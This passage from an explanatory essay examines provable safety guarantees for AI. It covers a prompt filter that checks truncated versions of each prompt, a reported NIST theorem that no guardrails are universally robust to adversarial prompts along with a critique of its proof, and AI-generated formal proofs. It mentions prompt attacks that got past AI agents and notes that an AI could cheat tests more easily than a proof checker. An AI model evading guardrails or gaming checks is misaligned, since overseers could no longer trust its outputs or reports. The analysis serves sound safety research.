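However, some guarantees can be proved for a procedure built around a language model, whatever the model's size. Suppose a filter checks each prompt, along with every version that has up to 20 words removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if it flags any version as harmful. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, an attacker cannot get that request through by adding up to 20 words at the end, because one of the versions checked is the original request. This guarantee requires up to 21 runs of the filter per prompt and doesn't cover rewording.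 The filter may also block more harmless prompts.

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical result that seems to rule out far more ambitious guarantees. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev said there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content.

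The preprint by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A policy blocks infinitely many of them. A checker is a program that confirms a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that, for every checker, there is a true statement related to the policy that the checker can never confirm. The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

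1. Take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm it for some x. Then a program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
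3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For large n the program is therefore much shorter than n bits.
4. So a short program outputs x, although the checker has confirmed that no short program does. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any x.

The argument shows that some facts about the complexity of prompts are unprovable. It doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets past the filter, because the statement in step 1 is about program length, not harm, and x is by definition a prompt that the policy blocks. Vassilev nevertheless concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

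A counterexample shows that this step fails. If a system accepts only 100 fixed questions, each with a stored answer that someone has checked, no prompt can make it output anything else. The theorem still applies to this system, because the system blocks infinitely many prompts and some facts about the complexity of those prompts are unprovable.

A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would be a perfect filter, but it would be far too long to build. The preprint's proof also has a gap. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker can't confirm is false, but the theorem requires it to be true.

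The conclusion may still be right for any chatbot useful enough to discuss almost anything, but the evidence for it is practical. Vassilev cites a public competition in which prompt attacks against AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is good advice regardless of the theorem, and it doesn't conflict with guaranteed safe AI, which also includes monitoring.

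Even a version of the theorem about harm would affect a gatekeeper differently from a filter. A filter that blocks only prompts it can prove harmful lets a harmful prompt through if no proof exists. A gatekeeper that accepts only plans it can prove safe would be less useful because it would reject some safe plans for the same reason, but it wouldn't accept an unsafe one as long as its world model and specification were right.

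### Cheap proofs and the choice of property

More recently, supporters of a mandate have argued that AI systems increasingly write the proofs themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that AI could automatically prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in one large collection in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. She acknowledges that the effort required for proofs has historically risen steeply with the size of a system, but she expects AI to change that.

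ARIA's decision to stop funding specialised AI suggests that it is confident in this forecast, but the decision does not measure what proofs cost. An AI also does not have to be trustworthy to write proofs. Dalrymple notes that cheating a proof checker is much harder for an AI than cheating a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases.

An AI can still prove the wrong property. Suppose someone writes the water tank's specification as "the level is between 20 and 90 units *after* six hours". The AI proposes to pump 20 units an hour for three hours and then stop. The final level will be between 50 and 80, so the proof succeeds. But the level may reach 95 after three hours, which is above the limit. A better prover would find this proof faster but wouldn't flag the problem, because the specification doesn't cover the level before six hours.

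Ammann similarly argues that in large projects, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. AI can help with this too, by suggesting specifications and looking for cases in which two of them differ. An AI agent also found some of the faulty theorems about SP1 Hypercube. But no proof can settle whether a town should accept a higher risk of running dry in return for a lower risk of flooding, because that depends on what people want.

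Cheaper proofs weaken the objections that a mandate costs too much, that too few people have the skills, and that proofs will take engineers away from testing. The last objection will remain if engineers have to review specifications instead. The savings are also likely to be smaller for the weights of large networks than for ordinary code, because some true properties of a network may have no short proof for an AI to find, however capable it is. Ammann hopes to avoid some of this difficulty with neural certificates, in which an AI finds a compact mathematical object that implies the property and a simpler program checks it.

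The objections about narrow properties and false assurance remain, and both problems could get worse if proofs become easy to produce. A manufacturer that once had to choose a few properties carefully could prove thousands of easy ones overnight and advertise the total. An assessor would then have to work out whether any of them mattered. Users also have to know that a proof applies to the system they are using, which is particularly hard with a chatbot that runs on someone else's computers. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems.

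The argument from cost is most convincing for ordinary software whose purpose engineers can state exactly, such as the verified firewall that Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration for ARIA's tools. Such a firewall could protect a power station from an attacker who uses AI, even if no one can prove anything about the attacker's model.
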